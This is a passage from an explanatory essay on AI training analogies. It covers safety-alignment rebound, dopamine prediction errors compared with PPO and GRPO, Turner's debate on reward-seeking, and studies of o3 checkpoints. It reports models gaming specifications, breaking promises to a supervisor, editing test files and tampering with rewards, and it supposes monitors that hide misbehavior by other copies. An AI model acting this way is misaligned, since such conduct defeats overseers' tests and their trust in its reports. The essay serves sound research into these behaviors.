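where *S* is the probability of an aligned answer, and the *p*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ are the probabilities of particular answers within the aligned and unaligned groups. Suppose that *S* is 0.9 and the unaligned answers are so varied that the second sum is close to zero. If the model always refuses with the same sentence, the rebound term is about −0.9. If it has ten equally likely refusals, the term is about −0.09. The experiments fitted this pattern. Models trained on one fixed refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals,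 even when the later training data consisted of harmless instructions. Developers can act on this by using more varied alignment data. The "force" exists only as part of a training update, however, so it gives a stored model no more of a pull than the spring did.

The same study found that models keep a trace of earlier training, whereas an ideal spring back at its rest length keeps no trace of having been stretched. The study tested models whose safety had returned to its starting level, measuring the probability they gave to the safe answers from their first round of training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the typical probability per token was 25% for the base model and 35% for a model that had first trained on safe answers for 1,024 steps. Some of that gap may come from later training on other answers to the same prompts, but the probability also rose with the length of the first training.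 Models with longer first training also relearned the safe behavior faster. The same was true of bad behavior, so a model that passes a behavioral test after corrective training may still relearn its old faults quickly. Metal that has been bent too far would be a closer comparison, since it is permanently changed.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026) combined the spring and basin metaphors and asked which harmless training examples do the most damage. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on 3,000 examples chosen by the size of the gradient each produced. The models kept 62% and 72% of their original basin score when trained on the examples with the largest gradients, compared with 83% and 88% for examples with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples also left the models closer to their pretrained versions, as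 elasticity predicts. But these examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's wordy style, so a change of format might explain the result without any elastic force. The researchers also tested whether the gradients pointed back toward the pretrained weights. They found modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41 in the final layers, and call this evidence preliminary.

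Nobody seems to have published a failed replication of the experiments by Ji and colleagues, but a related result is a reason for caution. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misbehavior, and further risky training did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers equalized the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. In the safety experiments by Huang and colleagues, the safe answers came from a language model and the unsafe ones from an older dataset, so differences in length or style could also have affected the speed of the rebound.

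## Dopamine and the reward signal

Certain neurons deep in the brain release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Neuroscientists took their best-known theory of what it does from machine learning, where researchers had developed the underlying idea from psychologists' experiments on animals. A writer who explains AI training in terms of dopamine is therefore using a theory that itself came from AI research.

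### From rats to an algorithm

Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. An experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows each time. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the light already predicted the food. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, called blocking, in the late 1960s. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit blocking with persuading psychologists that animals learn mainly when their predictions fail.

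In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula. In simplified form, each cue present on a trial changes in strength by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

where λ is the size of the outcome, *V*_total is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α is a learning rate. If the food is worth 1 and the light already has a strength of 1, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0 when the sound joins in, so the sound gains nothing.

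The formula treats a whole trial as a single event and ignores timing. In the 1980s Sutton and Barto extended it to work from moment to moment. Their method, temporal-difference learning, gives each moment a value *V*, the total reward to expect from then on. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If prospects improve from one moment to the next, the earlier moment's value was too low, and the algorithm raises it. It can do this before any reward arrives.

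### Monkeys and fruit juice

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) used this equation to explain recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice if it touched a lever when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

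The equation gives the same pattern. Let the juice be worth 1, set γ to 1, and treat the wait between light and juice as one step. The value before the light stays at 0, because the monkey can't tell when the light will come on.

| | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning (the light's value is 0) | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Halfway (0.5) | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
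| After learning (1) | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

A signal that only tracked juice would be the same in the first three rows of the last column. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed such responses. Reviewers were slow to accept the idea. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that an earlier paper was rejected seven times before it appeared in 1996.

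Recordings alone could not show that the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used a version of Kamin's experiment to test whether they do, activating rats' dopamine neurons with light. The rats then learned about the redundant cue, as they should if the burst acts as a prediction error.

### The same calculation in language-model training

PPO, the standard algorithm of early RLHF, uses temporal-difference errors. Developers train a value function alongside the language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as an additional copy of the model that predicts a value at each token. In the setup that *CDE* (2025) describes, the reward is zero for every token except the last, whose reward is the grader's score. Many developers also apply the KL penalty at each token, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning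 from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

In an example with a three-token answer and no KL penalty, the value function predicts a reward of 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.8 after the first token and 0.3 after the second, and then the grader awards 1. With γ at 1, the errors are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.7. The second token has a negative error, even though the answer got full marks, because it lowered the predicted reward. PPO then adds a share of the later errors to each token's own error. If it counts them in full, the advantages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7.

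According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, learning both a value function and a policy takes twice as much time and memory as learning a policy alone. Group-based methods such as GRPO therefore drop the value function and compare several answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average without dividing, which gives +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5.

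*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) points out that GRPO typically gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct proof gets as much credit as the decisive step. This resembles the 1972 formula more than temporal-difference learning, since there is one error per trial and nothing corresponds to the dopamine response shifting from the juice to the light. A monkey's expectation also comes from earlier trials, whereas GRPO's is the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, all scored at the same time.

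Group-based methods resemble dopamine neurons in one way, which is that both respond more strongly to surprising failures. If nine of ten answers are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −3, but if nine are wrong, each wrong answer gets only −0.33. In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, Naoshige Uchida of Harvard notes that dopamine dips more when an animal misses a reward it had a 90% chance of getting than when it had only a 10% chance.

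The closest counterpart of the dopamine signal is the temporal-difference error in PPO and, more loosely, the advantage in GRPO. The reward corresponds to the juice given to monkeys in the dopamine experiments.

### Pleasure, craving and action

In everyday speech, "a hit of dopamine" means a moment of pleasure. Most neuroscientists in the 1980s also thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Kent Berridge and his colleagues expected to confirm this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. They never ate, drank or sought any reward voluntarily, but when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips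 as usual.

Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no more enjoyment of it. Lip-licking is only indirect evidence that a rat enjoys its food, but the human evidence is consistent with this result. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they had become apathetic about such rewards.

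Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) uses quotation marks to distinguish this "wanting", which cues can trigger, from conscious desire. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They reported no effect from either and insisted they were sampling both equally, yet they pressed the cocaine button more.

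So dopamine is not the same thing as pleasure, even in rats. This undermines the argument that AI training must involve pleasure because it resembles dopamine signaling. Bartha requires an analogy to rest on a connection within its source, which he calls prior association, and here the connection between dopamine and pleasure is missing. Nothing in the update formulas represents pleasure either. A chatbot's claim to feel pleasure would add little evidence. Berridge predicted in 2018 that programs would soon talk about enjoying sunsets well enough to convince listeners that they had feelings.

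Dopamine contributes to craving in animals, partly by acting on behavior as it happens. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, reports that stimulating dopamine neurons makes rats more likely to start working for a reward, and that such effects on behavior appear within a couple of hundred milliseconds. In his recordings, dopamine also rose as rats got closer to the reward. The advantages in language-model training change the weights only after the model has finished its answer, so they can't affect the model while it is writing that answer. Whether training can still produce a model that pursues reward is a separate question.

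A reward's value to an animal also depends on the animal's condition. Food is worth less after a meal, and dopamine responses to a particular food shrink as soon as it loses its value. By contrast, a program that checks arithmetic gives the thousandth correct answer the same reward of 1 as the first.

### The dispute over the theory

The comparison so far assumes the 1997 theory, which neuroscientists disagree about. According to The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward*, the Princeton theorist Nathaniel Daw advised a colleague to fit the standard model to recordings from mice in a virtual maze. The model didn't fit, as some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement or the demands of the task. "I was just so blinded," Daw said later. He and his colleagues now propose that each neuron computes a prediction error from its own share of the available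 information.

Other studies have found dopamine signals for prediction errors that don't concern reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine responses to errors in predicting one neutral cue from another, at sites that also signaled ordinary reward errors. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, argue that some dopamine signals encode errors in predicting actions. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) found that dopamine in one brain region did match a reward error, but one based on only part of the information the animal could use to predict the outcome.

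These proposals keep the idea of a prediction error. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, went further and suggested that animals mostly learn by looking back. Someone who falls ill after dinner thinks back to the new restaurant and avoids it in future. In their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine marks an event as meaningful enough to search memory for its cause. The animal works out how often a cue came before the reward, compares this with chance, and converts the result into a forecast:

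$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{\text{rate of rewards}}{\text{rate of cues}}$$

If every reward followed a cue, but cues are twice as common as rewards, then a cue predicts a reward half the time.

The team measured dopamine release in mice in 11 tests where the two theories made different predictions. The results agreed with ANCCR every time.

| What the mice experienced | Prediction of standard temporal-difference models | Result |
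|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated drops of sugar water at random times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly | It grew |
| 2. A longer wait since the last drop | Smaller response | Larger response |
| 3. A sound that predicts sugar | Response to the sound develops together with licking | It came well before the licking |
| 4. A longer delay between sound and sugar (9 seconds instead of 3) | Smaller response to the sound | No significant change |
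| 5. No sugar at the old 3-second mark | A dip | No dip |
| 6. The sound without any sugar | Response fades as licking stops | It outlasted the licking |
| 7. Extra sugar without the sound | Response to the sound stays the same | It fell, faster than in test 6 |
| 8. A second sound before the first one's sugar arrives | A dip | A weaker but positive response |
| 9. Ordinary learning, observed moment by moment | Response moves back gradually from sugar to sound | No gradual movement |
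| 10. Two cues in a row before sugar | Response to the later cue rises first | Both rose together |
| 11. Two cues, with dopamine suppressed from the second cue until the sugar | No learning | Every mouse learned |

The first result is especially hard to reconcile with the standard theory. The prediction error should be largest when a reward is completely unexpected, so it cannot start low and then rise. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that sugar was good.

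Uchida replied that temporal-difference learning is a broad class of models and that the tests covered only simple versions. He also described an experiment that he thinks ANCCR can't explain. His group suddenly moved mice forward or backward in a virtual corridor with a reward at the end. Dopamine briefly rose after forward jumps and fell after backward ones, as it should if it tracks changes in value. Joe Paton, a neuroscientist in Lisbon, said his team had repeated the 2022 tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported the gradual shift that Jeong's team did not find in test 9.

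Jeong and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every version of the theory, because modelers can choose how an animal divides its experience into states. Vijay Namboodiri, who leads the group behind ANCCR, sees that freedom as the problem. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, he complains that defenders explain different experiments with different versions, so no single result can count against the whole family. He has a point, but that doesn't make ANCCR correct. The 2022 tests are strong evidence against the simple version that popular accounts use.

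Uchida also cites the success of temporal-difference learning in AI, including a program that played backgammon at a human level in the 1990s. That success shows that the algorithm uses memory efficiently but is weak evidence that mice use it.

Better evidence comes from the brain circuit itself. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a 2025 study from Uchida's laboratory, Campbell, Ra and colleagues trained mice with an odor followed by direct stimulation of dopamine fibers instead of a natural reward. The mice gradually developed a dopamine response to the odor and a dip in dopamine when the stimulation was omitted, though both were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. The researchers then stimulated a group of neurons that feed into the dopamine system in untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell when it stopped,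 roughly as the equation's *V*(*t*+1) − *V*(*t*) would.

From these responses they estimated a discount factor of about 0.53 per second, so a reward delayed by a second counts for about half as much. Another group estimated about 0.9. In language-model training, the discount factor is often 1, so a reward at the end of a long answer counts in full at the first token.

Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, quotes Namboodiri as saying that the finding does not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference in value. The two sides also still disagree about the behavioral evidence. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned association more when they arrive without a cue than when they have their own cue, and took this as evidence against ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) responds that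 mice may treat the two cues as equivalent, which would protect the original association.

In another 2026 study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice learned more from each reward when rewards were farther apart in time. If rewards come a tenth as often, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so they learn about the same amount per hour. Language-model training does not follow this rule, because the update does not depend on the time between answers.

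Recent reviews differ on how serious these problems are for the temporal-difference theory. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field to improve the theory significantly or abandon it, while *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* says that newer work has complicated the picture "without overturning it". The outcome matters to anyone who argues that a model trained with PPO must share some property with animals because their brains run the same algorithm. It won't change how PPO works, since its developers wrote temporal-difference errors into the algorithm.

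### Dopamine and treats in public explanations

Mesa writes that prediction errors "help brains and artificial-intelligence systems learn from experience", and attributes this to a long-standing model. This fairly describes the backgammon program and PPO, but readers thinking of chatbots could apply it too broadly. Pretraining also uses prediction errors, but it predicts the next token and involves no reward. GRPO uses rewards but does not learn to predict them.

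The hobby website *AI Dopamine* compares human preference data to dopamine. It is right that people's judgments help determine which answers training strengthens, but they do this by shaping the grader. The grader's counterpart in the monkey experiment would be the experimenter's rules for when to give juice. The dopamine signal comes later and depends on what the monkey expected.

Harvard's explainer uses the example of a rat that gets a treat for pressing a lever. The example correctly shows that consequences make a behavior more or less likely, but it also suggests that any reward strengthens whatever came before it. Suppose a reward model scores four answers at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8. If an answer's advantage is its score minus the average, the third answer has an advantage of zero and the fourth has a negative one, so the update makes the fourth answer less likely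 even though its reward was positive. Dopamine, as the 1997 theory describes it, is a better guide because the neurons fire less when a reward is smaller than expected.

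## Whether training on reward makes a model seek reward

Training a language model with rewards makes high-scoring answers more probable, but that alone doesn't show whether the model wants the rewards. People often infer that it does, just as a rat that presses a lever for food wants the food. A model could give high-scoring answers because it is trying to help the user, because certain habits happened to score well, or because it has worked out what the grader will accept. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when this conflicts with what users or developers want.

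### Turner's argument

According to Alex Turner, prominent writers on AI risk used to assume that reinforcement learning produces models that seek reward, more or less by definition. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner objected that they were confusing what training does with what the trained model pursues.

He gave the example of eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Those thoughts are about pizza, shops and friends, and reward does not automatically create thoughts about reward itself. If the person had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", the brain would strengthen that thought, and enough repetition could produce someone who pursues reward for its own sake.

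Turner then applied much the same test as McDermott did with G0034, renaming reward the "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so. Later the robot learns what the button does. It seems obvious that the robot would seize the button if we call it a "reward button", but much less obvious if we call it a "cognition-updater button". Past training strengthened the robot's computations about trash. If it now aims to clear up trash, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it might make the robot care about buttons. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

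He also rejected two general arguments for reward-seeking. The first relies on theorems that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. These theorems hold only if the system explores far more thoroughly than any real system does. A person who learned that way would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, if it was rewarding enough. The second argument is that training selects for high reward and so must produce models that pursue it. But suppose a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for pursuing reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

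Turner concluded in his essay that reward would probably not be a trained agent's main motive, though it might be a weaker one. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. In 2023 he added that the essay was about policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

### Were the textbooks wrong?

The field's standard introduction describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner saw such statements as evidence of a widespread mistake, which he said he had made himself while writing a PhD on the theory. Daniel Filan replied in a comment on Turner's essay that the statements Turner quoted from other well-known works were correct as written. One of these, from a survey, describes the agent's job as maximizing reinforcement, which Filan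 read as an explanation of what the algorithm is for. Another, from a paper on animal learning, describes animals as acting to obtain rewards. Filan took "rewards" to mean things like food and mates, which animals do value, while Turner thought the paper used the word for something closer to the brain's dopamine signal.

They disagreed about what "reward" meant in a few paragraphs of one paper, which suggests that the word confuses even specialists. "Agent" adds to the confusion because it can mean either the learning algorithm or the policy it produces. The textbooks and Turner can both be right, because an algorithm may be designed to maximize reward while the resulting policy has some other aim.

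Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more substantial objection. If a model understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will favor it. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of tasks and rewards only a wrong answer on those. A model that always completes the task correctly scores 95%, while one that predicts the grader perfectly scores 100%. This advantage doesn't appear in the red goal example, where both policies always earn the same reward. Turner doubted that training would reliably find the highest-scoring policy. The doubt is fair, since a policy gradient can only strengthen behavior that the model sometimes produces, but it becomes less reassuring as models get better at reasoning about their graders.

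The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that policy-gradient training can also produce a network that runs its own reward-maximizing procedure. A simple network that chooses between two levers learns to pull left if the left lever gives reward during training. If someone then swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left until many more updates have changed its weights. A second network has memory, receives the history of its rewards, and trains through many swaps. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other, even though its weights are now frozen.

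The second network behaves as if it were calculating the probability of a swap. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20%, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a swap has just happened. Each time the lever that had been good fails to pay, the odds of a swap are multiplied by four. After four failures the odds are about 1 to 4, and after a fifth they are just past even, so it becomes worth trying the other lever.

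This is a good counterexample to the claim that a policy-gradient method can never produce a policy that tracks reward. However, the second network receives its payoffs as input, which language models normally don't. Pulling the levers also yields only payoffs, with no separate task to give up for the sake of reward, so the example can't show whether the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

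### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

By 2025, language models were cheating on programming tests so often that people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He replied in December that "reward hacking" had covered two behaviors ever since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. Specification gaming means earning high reward by an unintended route, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. Reward optimization means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the program that computes it. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, and almost everything researchers had observed was specification gaming. He admitted that he had drafted a post saying he was partly wrong before he noticed that the word "reward" had misled him too.

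In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that reinforcement learning increases specification gaming. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to summarize several articles, but one file was empty, and the grading program checked only the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and made up a summary.

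The researchers compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming was 32% to 170% higher after training. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because before training some models made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat. These results show how training changes what models do but give little evidence about why. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit, without any belief about how a grader will score the result.

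There was little evidence on reward optimization itself when Turner wrote. He cited an older Anthropic study in which researchers led Claude step by step toward editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude made the edit in 8 of 33,000 trials. But a model can choose actions because they earn reward without editing its reward function, and Turner conceded that nobody had experimental data on that behavior.

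He also withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that for reward to become a model's main goal, training would have to strengthen thoughts about reward early on, when the system would not yet know what reward was. A language model, however, has read about reward before its first reinforcement learning update. It has also read stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and it might act out that stereotype. Turner therefore considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if someone published a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning met all of these conditions:

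1. When the choice is clear, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It does so more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
2. The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. An unintended way of completing the task does not count.

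A separate prediction is that any such behavior would come from stories about AI. To disprove it, a result would have to meet these conditions, and researchers would also need evidence that the stories were not the cause, such as a replication in a model trained without them.

Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer required only that a model reliably prefer reward over the task. His prediction is narrower because it adds the condition about influencing the signal, so a model could meet the definition without disproving the prediction.

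### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it isn't enough to tell whether they seek reward. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be loosely saying "to do well", imitating how AIs talk in the training data, seeking reward as a step toward some other goal, or pursuing reward for its own sake.

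Models can also act on beliefs about the grader that they never write down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examined checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. The study also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

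Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants sometimes reveals reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late o3 checkpoint that was supposed to give a user a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model may recognize such a conflict as a test. One model sided with the user because it expected the graders to reward that choice, so passing the test doesn't rule out reward-seeking.

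Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals describing what different parties prefer. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trains on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never show a model obeying anyone, so a model can't learn the behavior just by imitating them. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculate

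$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here *f* is a feature such as comprehensions, ¬*f* is its opposite, *G* is the grader, and *D* is the other party. The first rate is how often the model uses *f* when it believes the grader prefers *f* and the other party prefers ¬*f*. If the two rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. If the documents merely made comprehensions more memorable, both rates would rise together and the gap would stay near zero.

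The documents must also describe an opposing party's preference. In pilot experiments, they described only one party's. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions. A model whose only goal was to help users might likewise infer the users' preferences from the grader's.

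To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers suspect its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean toward the grader. This is plausible, but it means the method's readings of a single model are less trustworthy than the changes it measures between versions.

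### What happened during o3's training

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so they differ from the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. The copies covered three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. They gave these copies 14 sets of coding tasks.

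The average gap in the grader's favor grew against all three other parties from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little. This is the best evidence in the study, because if later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, the other gaps should have grown too. But the rise was clear on only two of the four sets of tasks that the researchers had also used to check the method, and mixed on the other two.

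They then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demand honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete the task. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

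| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint also had a much larger gap than the early one on a second test, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the researchers fine-tuned it on any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion did not make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished at all costs. The checkpoint mostly went against the leadership in both conditions, and its good behavior depended on the grader as much as its bad behavior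 did.

In one transcript, which the researchers selected as an example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership condemns broken promises. It still makes the promise and breaks it, after reasoning that the grader runs tests, that an honest refusal would fail them, and that it should complete the task.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The gaps generally grew for the other features and tasks too. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain why the gpt-oss model also followed the grader's preference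 about loops.

The evidence of a trend during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also needed extensive adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents did not change its beliefs. Each measurement is of a fine-tuned copy, which may differ from the original in unintended ways.

### What this means for Turner's prediction

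The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader rewards. They also support Turner's claim that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, because the early o3 checkpoint had also been trained on reward, yet its honesty depended much less on the grader. The two models that Redwood trained to hack also differed widely.

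These results don't refute Turner's prediction, because a model can be sensitive to its beliefs about a grader without trying to influence the reward signal. A model that chooses a coding style to suit the grader does not interfere with the signal. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task completes the task and expects reward for it, so it has not chosen reward over the task. The checkpoint that answered 4 did give up the user's task for an expected reward, but it did not tamper with anything, and the researchers had hand-picked the example. Redwood's models come closest to meeting the condition about influencing the signal, since they rewrote the tests that determined their reward. But this could still be specification gaming, and the study did not measure whether those models would choose reward over a completed task across varied situations.

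Turner's criteria are hard to meet, and developers have reason to worry about models that fall well short of them. If a model is honest only when it believes the grader rewards honesty, a good result on an honesty test is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading.

The results fit less well with his 2022 expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive. In the late o3 checkpoint, the grader outweighed every other party in the study, but the comparison left out other possible influences, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. The study also doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants approval only to avoid modification or gain influence later.

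### Other motives that would earn the same reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the usual focus on reward is too narrow, because training might just as easily produce a model that pursues something closely related to reward. The paper calls reward-seekers and these related models "fitness-seekers", borrowing "fitness" from evolutionary biology, because they pursue whatever leads training to keep and strengthen their behavior, or something close to it.

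The classic reward-seeker wants a high total reward for the current episode, such as one complete programming task. Another kind cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of rewards from that point on, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and a model can have either 1 point now or 1.5 points one step later. A model that seeks reward over the whole episode will wait for the 1.5 points, but a model that seeks return on its action will take the 1 point now, because discounting reduces the later 1.5 points to 0.75. In most language-model training, a single reward arrives at the end. Without discounting, both motives lead to the same behavior, so training doesn't favor either one.

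A third kind of model wants influence over how the developers' AI behaves after deployment, and would give up reward to get it. These differences matter for safety, for example when a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that cares only about its own reward has little reason to hide the other copy's misbehavior. One that wants influence might not report it, because the developer could respond by withdrawing the model.

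Redwood Research suggests looking for reward-seekers with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated system. A reward-seeker that believed the offer should set its reward to the maximum. But if developers then train against that behavior, they may teach the model to distrust such offers, or they may replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker that is harder to notice.

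The argument assumes that training favors simple goals that apply across many tasks. Redwood Research acknowledges that training is far from certain to produce fitness-seekers, partly because techniques such as inoculation prompting may let well-intentioned models score about as high. The o3 study can't distinguish between types of fitness-seeker, since the grader's approval would serve all their goals. A variation of its method might distinguish them by using documents in which the grader rewards one of two coding styles but the company deploys only models that use the other.

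### A "functional welfare" axis

The word "reward" also suggests that getting it feels good, or at least that it registers in the model as success. Researchers have looked for a representation of success in models without assuming that models feel anything. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* defines a model's functional welfare roughly as the behavior and tendencies that reflect its internal representation of how well it is doing by its own goals. It cites Gemma 3, a Google model that acts increasingly frustrated when its answers are repeatedly rejected.

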